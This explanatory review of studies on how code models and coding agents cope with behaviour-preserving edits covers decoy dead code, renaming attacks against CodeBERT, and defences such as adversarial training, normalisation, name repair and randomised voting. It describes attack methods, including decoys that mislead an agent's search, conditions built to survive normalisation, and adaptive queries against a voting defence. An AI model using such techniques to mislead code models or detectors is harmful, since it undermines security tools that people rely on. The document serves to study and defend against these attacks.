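A coding agent receives a bug report, searches the project, edits files and runs tests, often over dozens of steps, rather than giving a single answer about a piece of code. A program called a scaffold gives the agent's model the tools to do this and passes back the results.

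In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still fix bugs after harmless edits to the project. They ran Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds. The mini-SWE agent scaffold uses a single agent, while OpenCode can hand parts of the work to subagents. The tasks were 28 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved every task at least once.

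The researchers wrote 14 kinds of edit for Python, including the usual renames, rewritten loops and dead code, and two kinds of decoy. The decoys add dead code that repeats a method name or piece of text from the bug report, so it turns up when the agent searches for those words. For each edited version of a project, a program picked three kinds of edit at random and applied them to 70% of the suitable places in the chosen files. The chosen files always included those the agent would have to change.

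The researchers applied each kind of edit throughout three large projects and ran the projects' own tests. All 42,971 tests gave the same result as before. This is strong evidence that the edits preserve behaviour in similar code, although it covers only behaviour that the tests examine.

Agents are partly random, so one failure on an edited project means little. Suppose that an agent fixes a certain bug 90% of the time and that edits don't affect it at all. In 20 runs on edited versions, it would still fail at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Under the rule used for CodeBERT, where one wrong answer is enough, this would count as a successful attack. Mahmud and colleagues instead ran each agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 edited versions, and compared the rates:

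$$\Delta = r_0 - r_p$$

Here $r_0$ is the share of runs on the original code that fixed the bug, and $r_p$ is the same share for runs on the edited code. An agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs before the edits and 16 of 20 afterwards has a drop of 10 percentage points.

Running each edited version only once is the best use of a fixed number of runs. If *R* runs are divided into versions with *K* runs each, the variance of the estimated success rate is

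$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

where σ² measures how much the versions differ in difficulty and ν measures the agent's own randomness. Repeating a version increases *K*, which makes the estimate less precise.

The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Six of these drops were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about one. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro.

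Which model lost the most depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost only 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 points with OpenCode, the most. MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop of all with mini-SWE agent but the smallest of the four with OpenCode. Some of these differences may be noise, since most of the drops are small, though Qwen's change of about five points is less likely to be noise than MiniMax's change of about two.

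Averaged over the models, the success rate fell less with mini-SWE agent, the simpler scaffold, than with OpenCode. The drop was 1.34 points versus 1.88 on SWE-bench Verified, and 1.88 versus 3.65 on SWE-bench Pro. Mahmud and colleagues describe the simpler scaffold as consistently more robust, but MiniMax on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro both did better with OpenCode, so someone choosing a scaffold for one model can't rely on the average.

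Three bugs accounted for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop, and on one of them the success rate fell by 50 points. Success also rose sharply in some comparisons, including one 55-point improvement for MiniMax. With only 20 runs on each side, the results for single bugs are very uncertain. Of the 432 comparisons, 14 were statistically significant, and chance alone could produce about that many. The evidence that edits do harm comes from the overall pattern, in which success fell in 144 comparisons and rose in 79.

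The edits also made successful runs more expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost per successful run rose in all eight combinations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 9% to 13% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent. The agents usually read more text at each step. With mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 instead took about 20% fewer steps but wrote more than twice as much in each.

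The researchers read 20 of the runs to find out what went wrong. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the bug report, and the decoys misled it. In another, a test failed in code where an edit had split a piece of text in two. Kimi attributed the failure to the split rather than to its own change, and submitted a wrong fix.

Agents could also undo the edits. In one run, MiniMax looked through the project's history, found that the latest change had added the strange code, and reverted it. Agents did this so often when there were too many decoys that the researchers had to limit the number. In a real project, the odd code might not all come from a single recent change, so the experiment may understate the harm.

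### Predicting what a program returns

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave 14 models a simpler task, predicting the exact output of a short Python function from the CRUXEval benchmark for a given input. They edited the functions in two ways. One set of edits swapped operands, blocks and kinds of loop, or added dead code. The other replaced every name with a common one from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names looked ordinary but usually didn't fit.

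They ran each edited function on the benchmark's input to confirm that its output hadn't changed. This check is sufficient because the model has to predict the output only for that input.

Most of the models changed little, but there were exceptions:

| Model | Original code | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 8 billion parameters | 67.82% | 61.66% | 61.25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | about 76.4% | about 76.4% |
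| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% | 98.37% |

When functions that GPT-5.2 had first got right were edited, it got at least 23% of them wrong, even though no one had searched for edits that would mislead it. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a large model with a high score may still fail after harmless changes to the code.

Sensitivity to the code's form may not explain the drop, though. GPT-5.2 also fell from 99.12% to 79.61% when the researchers left the functions alone and changed only the inputs. Partial memorisation of the benchmark's answers could explain a drop of 20 to 23 points after any kind of change. The settings could also have contributed, because the researchers used each company's defaults. The researchers tested neither explanation, and Gemini 3 Pro started with the same near-perfect score but did not show the same drop.

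GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, dropped only from 96.78% to 96.61% when the inputs changed. Spiess and colleagues suspect that it is a quantized and perhaps distilled version of GPT-5, and that quantization made it more robust. Awal and colleagues compressed models themselves and found that this made them less robust. Since OpenAI's method isn't public, the direct comparison by Awal and colleagues is better evidence about compression, although it covers much smaller models.

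### Why the results differ

HogVul and Strike search for one edit that fools CodeBERT, while the two studies of large models measure the average effect of edits chosen without looking at the model's answers. In the earlier example, each edit had a 0.2% chance of success, so an attacker who tried 1,500 of them succeeded 95% of the time, but a test with one random edit per program would lower the same model's score by only 0.2 points. A drop of a few points for an agent therefore doesn't show that it would resist a search. Mahmud and colleagues likewise call their results lower bounds on the damage.

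A search against an agent would be much harder to run. The agent study needed 2,160 runs for each combination of model and scaffold, and each run involved many calls to the model. Strike made about 1,500 queries for a single function. An attacker would also get less information from each run, because an agent either fixes the bug or doesn't, while the CodeBERT detectors output a confidence score after every edit.

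The tasks differ too. A detector reads the code once and gives one of two answers, so a slight shift in confidence can change its answer. An agent can run the program, find that a branch never executes, and recover from a wrong guess. But it can also go wrong in more places. Unlike a model that reads one function, it has to search through the project, and the decoys mislead that search.

CodeBERT's small size, 125 million parameters, doesn't explain everything, because a larger model that is barely better than guessing at its task can be just as easy to mislead. Strike also succeeded 99.96% of the time against a vulnerability detector based on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a model about twelve times as large. Before the attack, that detector was right on only 61.86% of the functions, slightly fewer than CodeBERT.

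## Which defences make code models more robust to these edits?

Ordinary training lowers a model's error on programs as people wrote them, so a model can score well without learning that renaming a variable doesn't change what the program does. Adversarial training lowers the model's error on the hardest version of each program that the allowed edits can produce. Other defences leave the model unchanged and either clean up its input or take a vote over its predictions on many altered copies of the program.

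The easiest way to test a defence is to replay edits that fooled the undefended model. A harder test is to use an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and searches for edits that fool the defended model. Most of the figures below come from replayed or fixed edits, so the defences may be weaker than they look.

### Training on the worst edit

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, defined an adversary that picks a sequence of *k* edits from a fixed set of behaviour-preserving ones, then trained models to withstand it. In symbols, with *J* as the loss, θ as the model's weights and $T^k$ as the set of such sequences, the aim is

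$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t \in T^k} J(\theta, t(x), y)\Big]$$

For a program *x* with the correct answer *y*, the attacker maximises the model's loss by finding the edits that raise it the most. The trainer adjusts the weights to minimise the average of this worst-case loss. Training alternates between the two steps because each change to the weights may make a different edit the worst one.

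Data augmentation takes less computation than adversarial training. It minimizes the average loss over random edits instead of the maximum loss over allowed edits. Suppose a program has 1,000 allowed edits, and the loss is 0.1 on 998 of them and 5 on the other two. The average loss is about 0.11, so augmentation has little loss to reduce. But the maximum is 5, and an attacker needs only one of the two bad edits to reach it.

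Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation, though. If a search takes 2,000 queries per program, one pass over the 21,854 training functions for vulnerability prediction takes about 44 million queries. Many researchers therefore settle for adversarial retraining, which Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) describe as continuing to train the attacked model on the examples the attack generated. If the attack runs only once, those examples go out of date as the model's weights change.

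A defence called SPACE searches during training for the worst case among the lists of numbers that represent code inside the model. Most of these lists match no actual name, but a model that withstands a whole region of them also withstands the real names inside it. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code*, tested SPACE on a CodeBERT vulnerability detector. The average success rate of three attacks fell from 42.4% to 27.3%. RoPGen, which trains on programs whose coding style has been changed automatically, lowered it to 21.8% but took 39 hours to prepare, compared with 37 minutes for SPACE.

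Both defences raised ordinary accuracy in that test, from 61.9% to 64.2% with SPACE and to 63.4% with RoPGen. Yefet and colleagues had earlier found that some defences sharply reduced the success of their renaming attack but lowered accuracy by a relative 2%, for example from 80% to 78.4%.

Adversarial training comes from image recognition, but the basic argument still works for a finite set of edits to code. If one edit, $t^*$, is strictly worse than all the others, a tiny change in the weights leaves it the worst, so

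$$\nabla_\theta \max_t J(\theta, t(x), y) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta, t^*(x), y)$$

A small enough training step on the edited version of a program with the highest loss lowers the worst-case loss. A step on another version may not, and sampling a few thousand edits isn't enough to confirm that the worst one has been found.

In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) developed a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against such edits and derived a simple training method from it. They also built a new attack, which they report was more effective than earlier ones against both defended and undefended models. Their training method made every model they tested more robust than competing defences did. This also held against the new attack, which tests a defence better than old examples from weaker attacks do.

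### Does training on one kind of edit protect against another?

*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* has the most detailed evidence on this, comparing models retrained on three kinds of edit. For GraphCodeAttack's inserted code, the researchers used plain augmentation, giving each training program a 50% chance of receiving up to five dead-code insertions. For CARROT, they trained on renamed programs that had changed the target model's answer or lowered its confidence. For ALERT, they used the fine-tuned models from ALERT's repository.

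They then replayed the examples that their attacks had generated against the original models. These are the shares that the retrained GraphCodeBERT models got right on authorship attribution:

| Retrained on | GraphCodeAttack's insertions | ALERT's renames | CARROT's renames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 41.4% | 91.4% | 2.5% |
| ALERT's renames | 2.7% | 96.2% | 2.5% |
| CARROT's renames | 1.0% | 51.4% | 0.0% |

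Training on ALERT's renames gave almost no protection against inserted code. Training on insertions protected against the renames nearly as well as training on them did. More than half of the insertions still worked after that training, though.

The bottom row gives a reason to doubt that insertions teach a model something more general. The model trained on CARROT's renames got none of CARROT's own examples right, but it got half of ALERT's right. ALERT stops as soon as the answer changes, so many of its examples may only just fool the original model, and almost any further training could be enough for the model to get them right. The experiment has no control model retrained on unedited programs, which would show how much of the improvement comes from further training alone.

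Training also transferred much better with CodeBERT. It got 60.7% of the insertions right after training on ALERT's renames, compared with 76.6% after training on insertions.

On the other two tasks, the choice of training edits mattered less. For vulnerability prediction, it changed accuracy on insertions by less than 3 points. Accuracy there was always between 57% and 61%, not far below the models' accuracy of about 64% on ordinary functions, so a retrained model could score that well even if its errors had only moved to different functions. The choice made more difference on ALERT's renames, where CodeBERT got 88.1% right after training on them and 73.6% after training on insertions. For clone detection, every retrained model got between 90% and 98% right on every set of examples, and the choice changed the result by less than 5 points.

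The paper concludes that insertions protect about as well as ALERT's renames, partly because a statistical test on the authorship results found no significant difference (p = 0.893). But the test had only six figures for each kind of training, and pooling them hides the 39-point gap on insertions in the table. The clearer advantage of augmenting with insertions is that it takes less computation, since it doesn't require an attack on every training program. The researchers didn't run new attacks on the retrained models or report their accuracy on unedited code.

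### Training a model to rewrite code

A model that can write many versions of the same program may be less dependent on any one version. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, trained language models to do this before training them to edit code on request. The first stage uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of roughly

$$R = \alpha\,[\text{compiles}] + \beta\,[\text{same outputs on the tests}]$$

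where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The training rejects exact copies, so the model can't earn the reward by returning its input, but a simple rename counts. The second stage adds a reward for carrying out the requested edit. When the finished model receives a request, it first writes an equivalent version of the program and then edits that version.

The researchers tested robustness on EditBench, a set of real editing requests, by changing the documentation, syntax and layout of the code. "Same outcome" is the share of problems on which the model passed both times or failed both times:

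| Model | Solved, original code | Solved, changed code | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.93% | 47.22% | 76.85% |
| QwQ-32B, trained only on editing | 53.70% | 50.93% | 75.00% |
| o4-mini | 57.41% | 53.70% | 83.33% |
| SemRep, built on QwQ-32B | 57.41% | 53.70% | 88.89% |

SemRep's outcomes were the most stable, but its score fell by 3.7 points, as much as o4-mini's and slightly more than the editing-only model's. The percentages are consistent with a set of 108 problems, which would mean that SemRep's outcome changed 12 times and the editing-only model's 27 times. Some of these changes may be noise, because a language model can pass and then fail on identical code. Repeated runs on the original code would measure how often this happens.

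Li and colleagues report a 6.7% robustness gain over the editing-only baseline, but that figure matches the relative gap to o4-mini. The gap to the baseline is larger, at 13.9 points. They suggest the gain could come from the training or from the rewriting step, which might convert unusual code into a more familiar form. The robustness test doesn't separate these two possible causes.

SemRep solved more of the original problems than the baseline with the same training budget, so its ordinary performance didn't suffer. But the changes to the code were fixed in advance, without searching for ones that would mislead SemRep. The training also depends on good tests. If they miss part of a program, the model can receive a full reward for a version that breaks that part.

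### Normalising code before the prediction

Instead of teaching a model to ignore an edit, a tool can remove it from the input. Normalisation converts every program to a standard form before the model reads it. With uniform renaming, `total` becomes:

```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    v3 = 0
    for v4 in v1:
        if v4 < v2:
            v3 += v4
    return v3
```

If an attacker changes `result` to `subtotal`, the normalised text is the same, so the model must give the same answer. This holds however long an adaptive attacker searches, provided the tool standardises that name. Names of library functions usually have to stay, because a detector uses them to identify calls to `free` or `strcpy`.

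Reformatting gives a similar guarantee for layout. A tool that reprints the program from its syntax tree, leaving out comments, also removes extra spaces, blank lines and any redundant brackets the tree doesn't record. Other edits need their own rules. For instance, to cancel the swap from `price < limit` to `limit > price`, the tool has to write all comparisons in one direction.

The tool should remove unused code before it numbers the names. Suppose an attacker adds an unused variable at the top of `total`. If the tool numbers the names first, the new variable becomes `v3`, `result` becomes `v4` and `price` becomes `v5`, so one insertion changes names throughout the function.

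Simple dead code, such as GraphCodeAttack's branches behind `false && (...)`, is easy to remove. Removing it before the model processes the program would also help GraphCodeBERT. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* points out that GraphCodeBERT's data-flow graph includes dead branches, so inserted code can alter the graph.

But an attacker who expects this step can use a condition that takes more work to evaluate:

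```python
    if limit * limit < 0:
        result = 0
```

For ordinary numbers, a square is never negative, so the assignment never runs. A tool that only simplifies constants can't detect this, so it has to keep the branch. A rule about squares would cover this case but not the endless other facts of this kind. Deleting every suspicious branch would be worse, because some do run, and one of them might contain the flaw a vulnerability detector is meant to find.

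Normalisation also discards information that the model may need. A summary of the standard version of `total` can describe it as adding the values below a threshold, but can't identify those values as prices. Authorship attribution would be harmed more, since programmers differ largely in their names, comments and layout. Vulnerability prediction depends less on style, but a name such as `buffer_size` still helps to show what a check is for. The model would also need training on normalised code, which would otherwise differ from its training data as much as many adversarial edits do.

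Accuracy on clean code could therefore fall, by an amount that depends on the task. The potential benefit is large, since Strike's average success rate against CodeBERT was only 29% without renaming. However, a model trained on normalised code might rely more on structure, so structural edits might mislead it more often than that 29% suggests.

### Repairing suspicious names

In their paper on judging names with GPT-4, Mu and colleagues propose EP-Shield, a defence meant to keep useful names. A language model rates how natural a program's names are on a scale from 1 to 5. If the score is low, the language model replaces the suspicious names with ones that suit the code, and the target model then receives the repaired version.

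To build it, the researchers collected over 50,000 successful renaming attacks, with a rating and explanation from GPT-4 for each. GPT-4 also repaired the code, and they kept over 46,000 repairs that restored the target model's correct answer. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on half of each collection and tested it on the other half. The table shows how often each defence restored CodeBERT's correct output, averaged over four renaming attacks:

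| Task | Adversarial retraining | GPT-4 repairs | EP-Shield repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.3% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Vulnerability prediction | 92.2% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
| Summarisation | 74.7% | 92.0% | 91.1% |

The largest advantage over retraining was for CodeGPT on clone detection, at 98.2% versus 20.8%. On the same task, retraining scored about 89% with CodeBERT and about 90% with PLBART, so the 20.8% looks more like a training run that went wrong than a typical result.

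EP-Shield also did well against RNNS, an attack absent from its training data. On vulnerability prediction, it restored 87% to 99.5% of the correct answers, depending on the target model, compared with 66% to 82% for retraining. On authorship attribution, a task it hadn't trained on, it restored 69% to 77%. This task may be harder partly because repairing a name can erase a clue to who wrote the code.

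The repairs don't have to be very good to work, because an attack searches for one particular combination of names, and many other combinations don't have the same effect. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen's repairs undid 81% of ALERT's edits and 64% of MHM's on clone detection with CodeBERT.

Detecting the edits is harder when the new names look reasonable. With a cut-off score of 2, EP-Shield wrongly flagged 3.9% of clean programs for vulnerability prediction, 6.1% for clone detection and 9.5% for summarisation. GPT-4 gave a score of 3 or more to 47% of BeamAttack's successful edits against the PLBART summariser, so a detector that gave the same scores would miss those edits. Raising the cut-off to 3 would catch more of them, but it would also flag 16.8% of clean programs for summarisation. The paper doesn't report how accurate the target models are on clean programs after EP-Shield has "repaired"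 them.

An adaptive attacker would look for names that fool the target model and still score well. Mu and colleagues suggest using the score as a constraint on future attacks, but they don't test EP-Shield against such an attack. EP-Shield also covers only renames, not inserted code. With 7 billion parameters, it is 56 times the size of CodeBERT, so it takes a lot of compute to use as a filter for a small detector.

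### Voting over randomly renamed copies

If an attack depends on one exact combination of names, small random changes may be enough to break it. Han and colleagues based a defence called EnBecome on this idea. It makes 100 copies of a program. In each copy, it picks about 90% of the names at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them. For example, `limit` might become `limQit` in one copy and `lmit` in another. The target model classifies every copy, and EnBecome returns the majority answer.

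With CodeBERT, the defence cut the average success rate of MHM, ALERT and CODA from 42.4% to 9.7% on vulnerability prediction and from 21.5% to 1.3% on clone detection. Accuracy on unedited code barely changed. The abstract reports a 0.29% drop for vulnerability prediction, but the results table shows a rise from 61.86% to 62.15%. Other models lost a little accuracy (GraphCodeBERT's fell from 64.3% to 63.1%, for example), and accuracy fell by 4.26% on CodeChef, a different dataset. On vulnerability prediction, the defence took 0.72 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for SPACE and RoPGen.

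EnBecome also reports a certified radius for each program. This is a number of names, *r*, such that changing any *r* of them supposedly can't alter the majority answer. The argument starts from a program with *h* names, of which each copy keeps *k* and hides the rest. If an attacker changes *r* names, the chance that at least one of them stays visible in a copy is

$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

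When all the changed names are hidden, the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the model's answer is the same too. The attack can therefore affect the vote only through the other copies. Let $\underline{g}$ and $\overline{g}$ be lower and upper estimates of how often the model gives the correct answer on random copies. The method certifies *r* changes if

$$\underline{g} - \beta\,\overline{g} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

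Suppose a function has ten names, each copy keeps one of them, and all 100 copies give the correct answer. At the paper's confidence level of 99.9%, the lower estimate is 0.933 and the upper estimate is almost 1. If the attacker changes four names, β is 0.4 and the left side is 0.533, so the method certifies four changes. With five changes, the left side falls to 0.433, and the method can't certify them.

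On average, the radius was 1.63 out of 6.55 names for vulnerability prediction and 2.39 out of 8.20 for clone detection. Because these are averages, they don't guarantee that the model's prediction for any particular program will withstand one or two renames. They are also small compared with the number of renames in real attacks. In the RNNS experiments, a successful ALERT attack on CodeBERT renamed about 5.6 variables.

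However, the proof doesn't match the method, because it assumes that hiding a name removes it completely, while EnBecome only changes some of its characters. If the attacker renames `limit` to `ceiling`, the original might become `lmit` and the edited version `ceilng`, so the copies still differ. The theorem would apply if the tool replaced each hidden name with a neutral placeholder, but the model might then be less accurate.

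The proof also multiplies the chance of a correct answer by the chance that a changed name stays visible. This is valid only if the two are independent, but a model may well be right more often when a helpful name is visible. Using β alone in place of $\beta\,\overline{g}$ would correct this but shrink the radius for some programs.

Even with both repairs, the certificate would cover only changes to names. CODA also changes a program's structure, and the drop in its success rate on vulnerability prediction, from 44.4% to 11.7%, is a measured result without a guarantee. The certificate would apply only to the majority vote, not to a single answer from the underlying model, and only with the stated confidence. The procedure also needs the correct label, which nobody has for a new program. Without that label, the method could certify at most that the vote is stable, not that it is correct.

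Han and colleagues don't describe an attacker who searches for names that make the vote itself come out wrong. If the system revealed the vote count, such an attacker could query the whole system and keep the renames that reduced the number of votes for the correct answer. At 2,000 queries per program, the defender would have to run the model 200,000 times.
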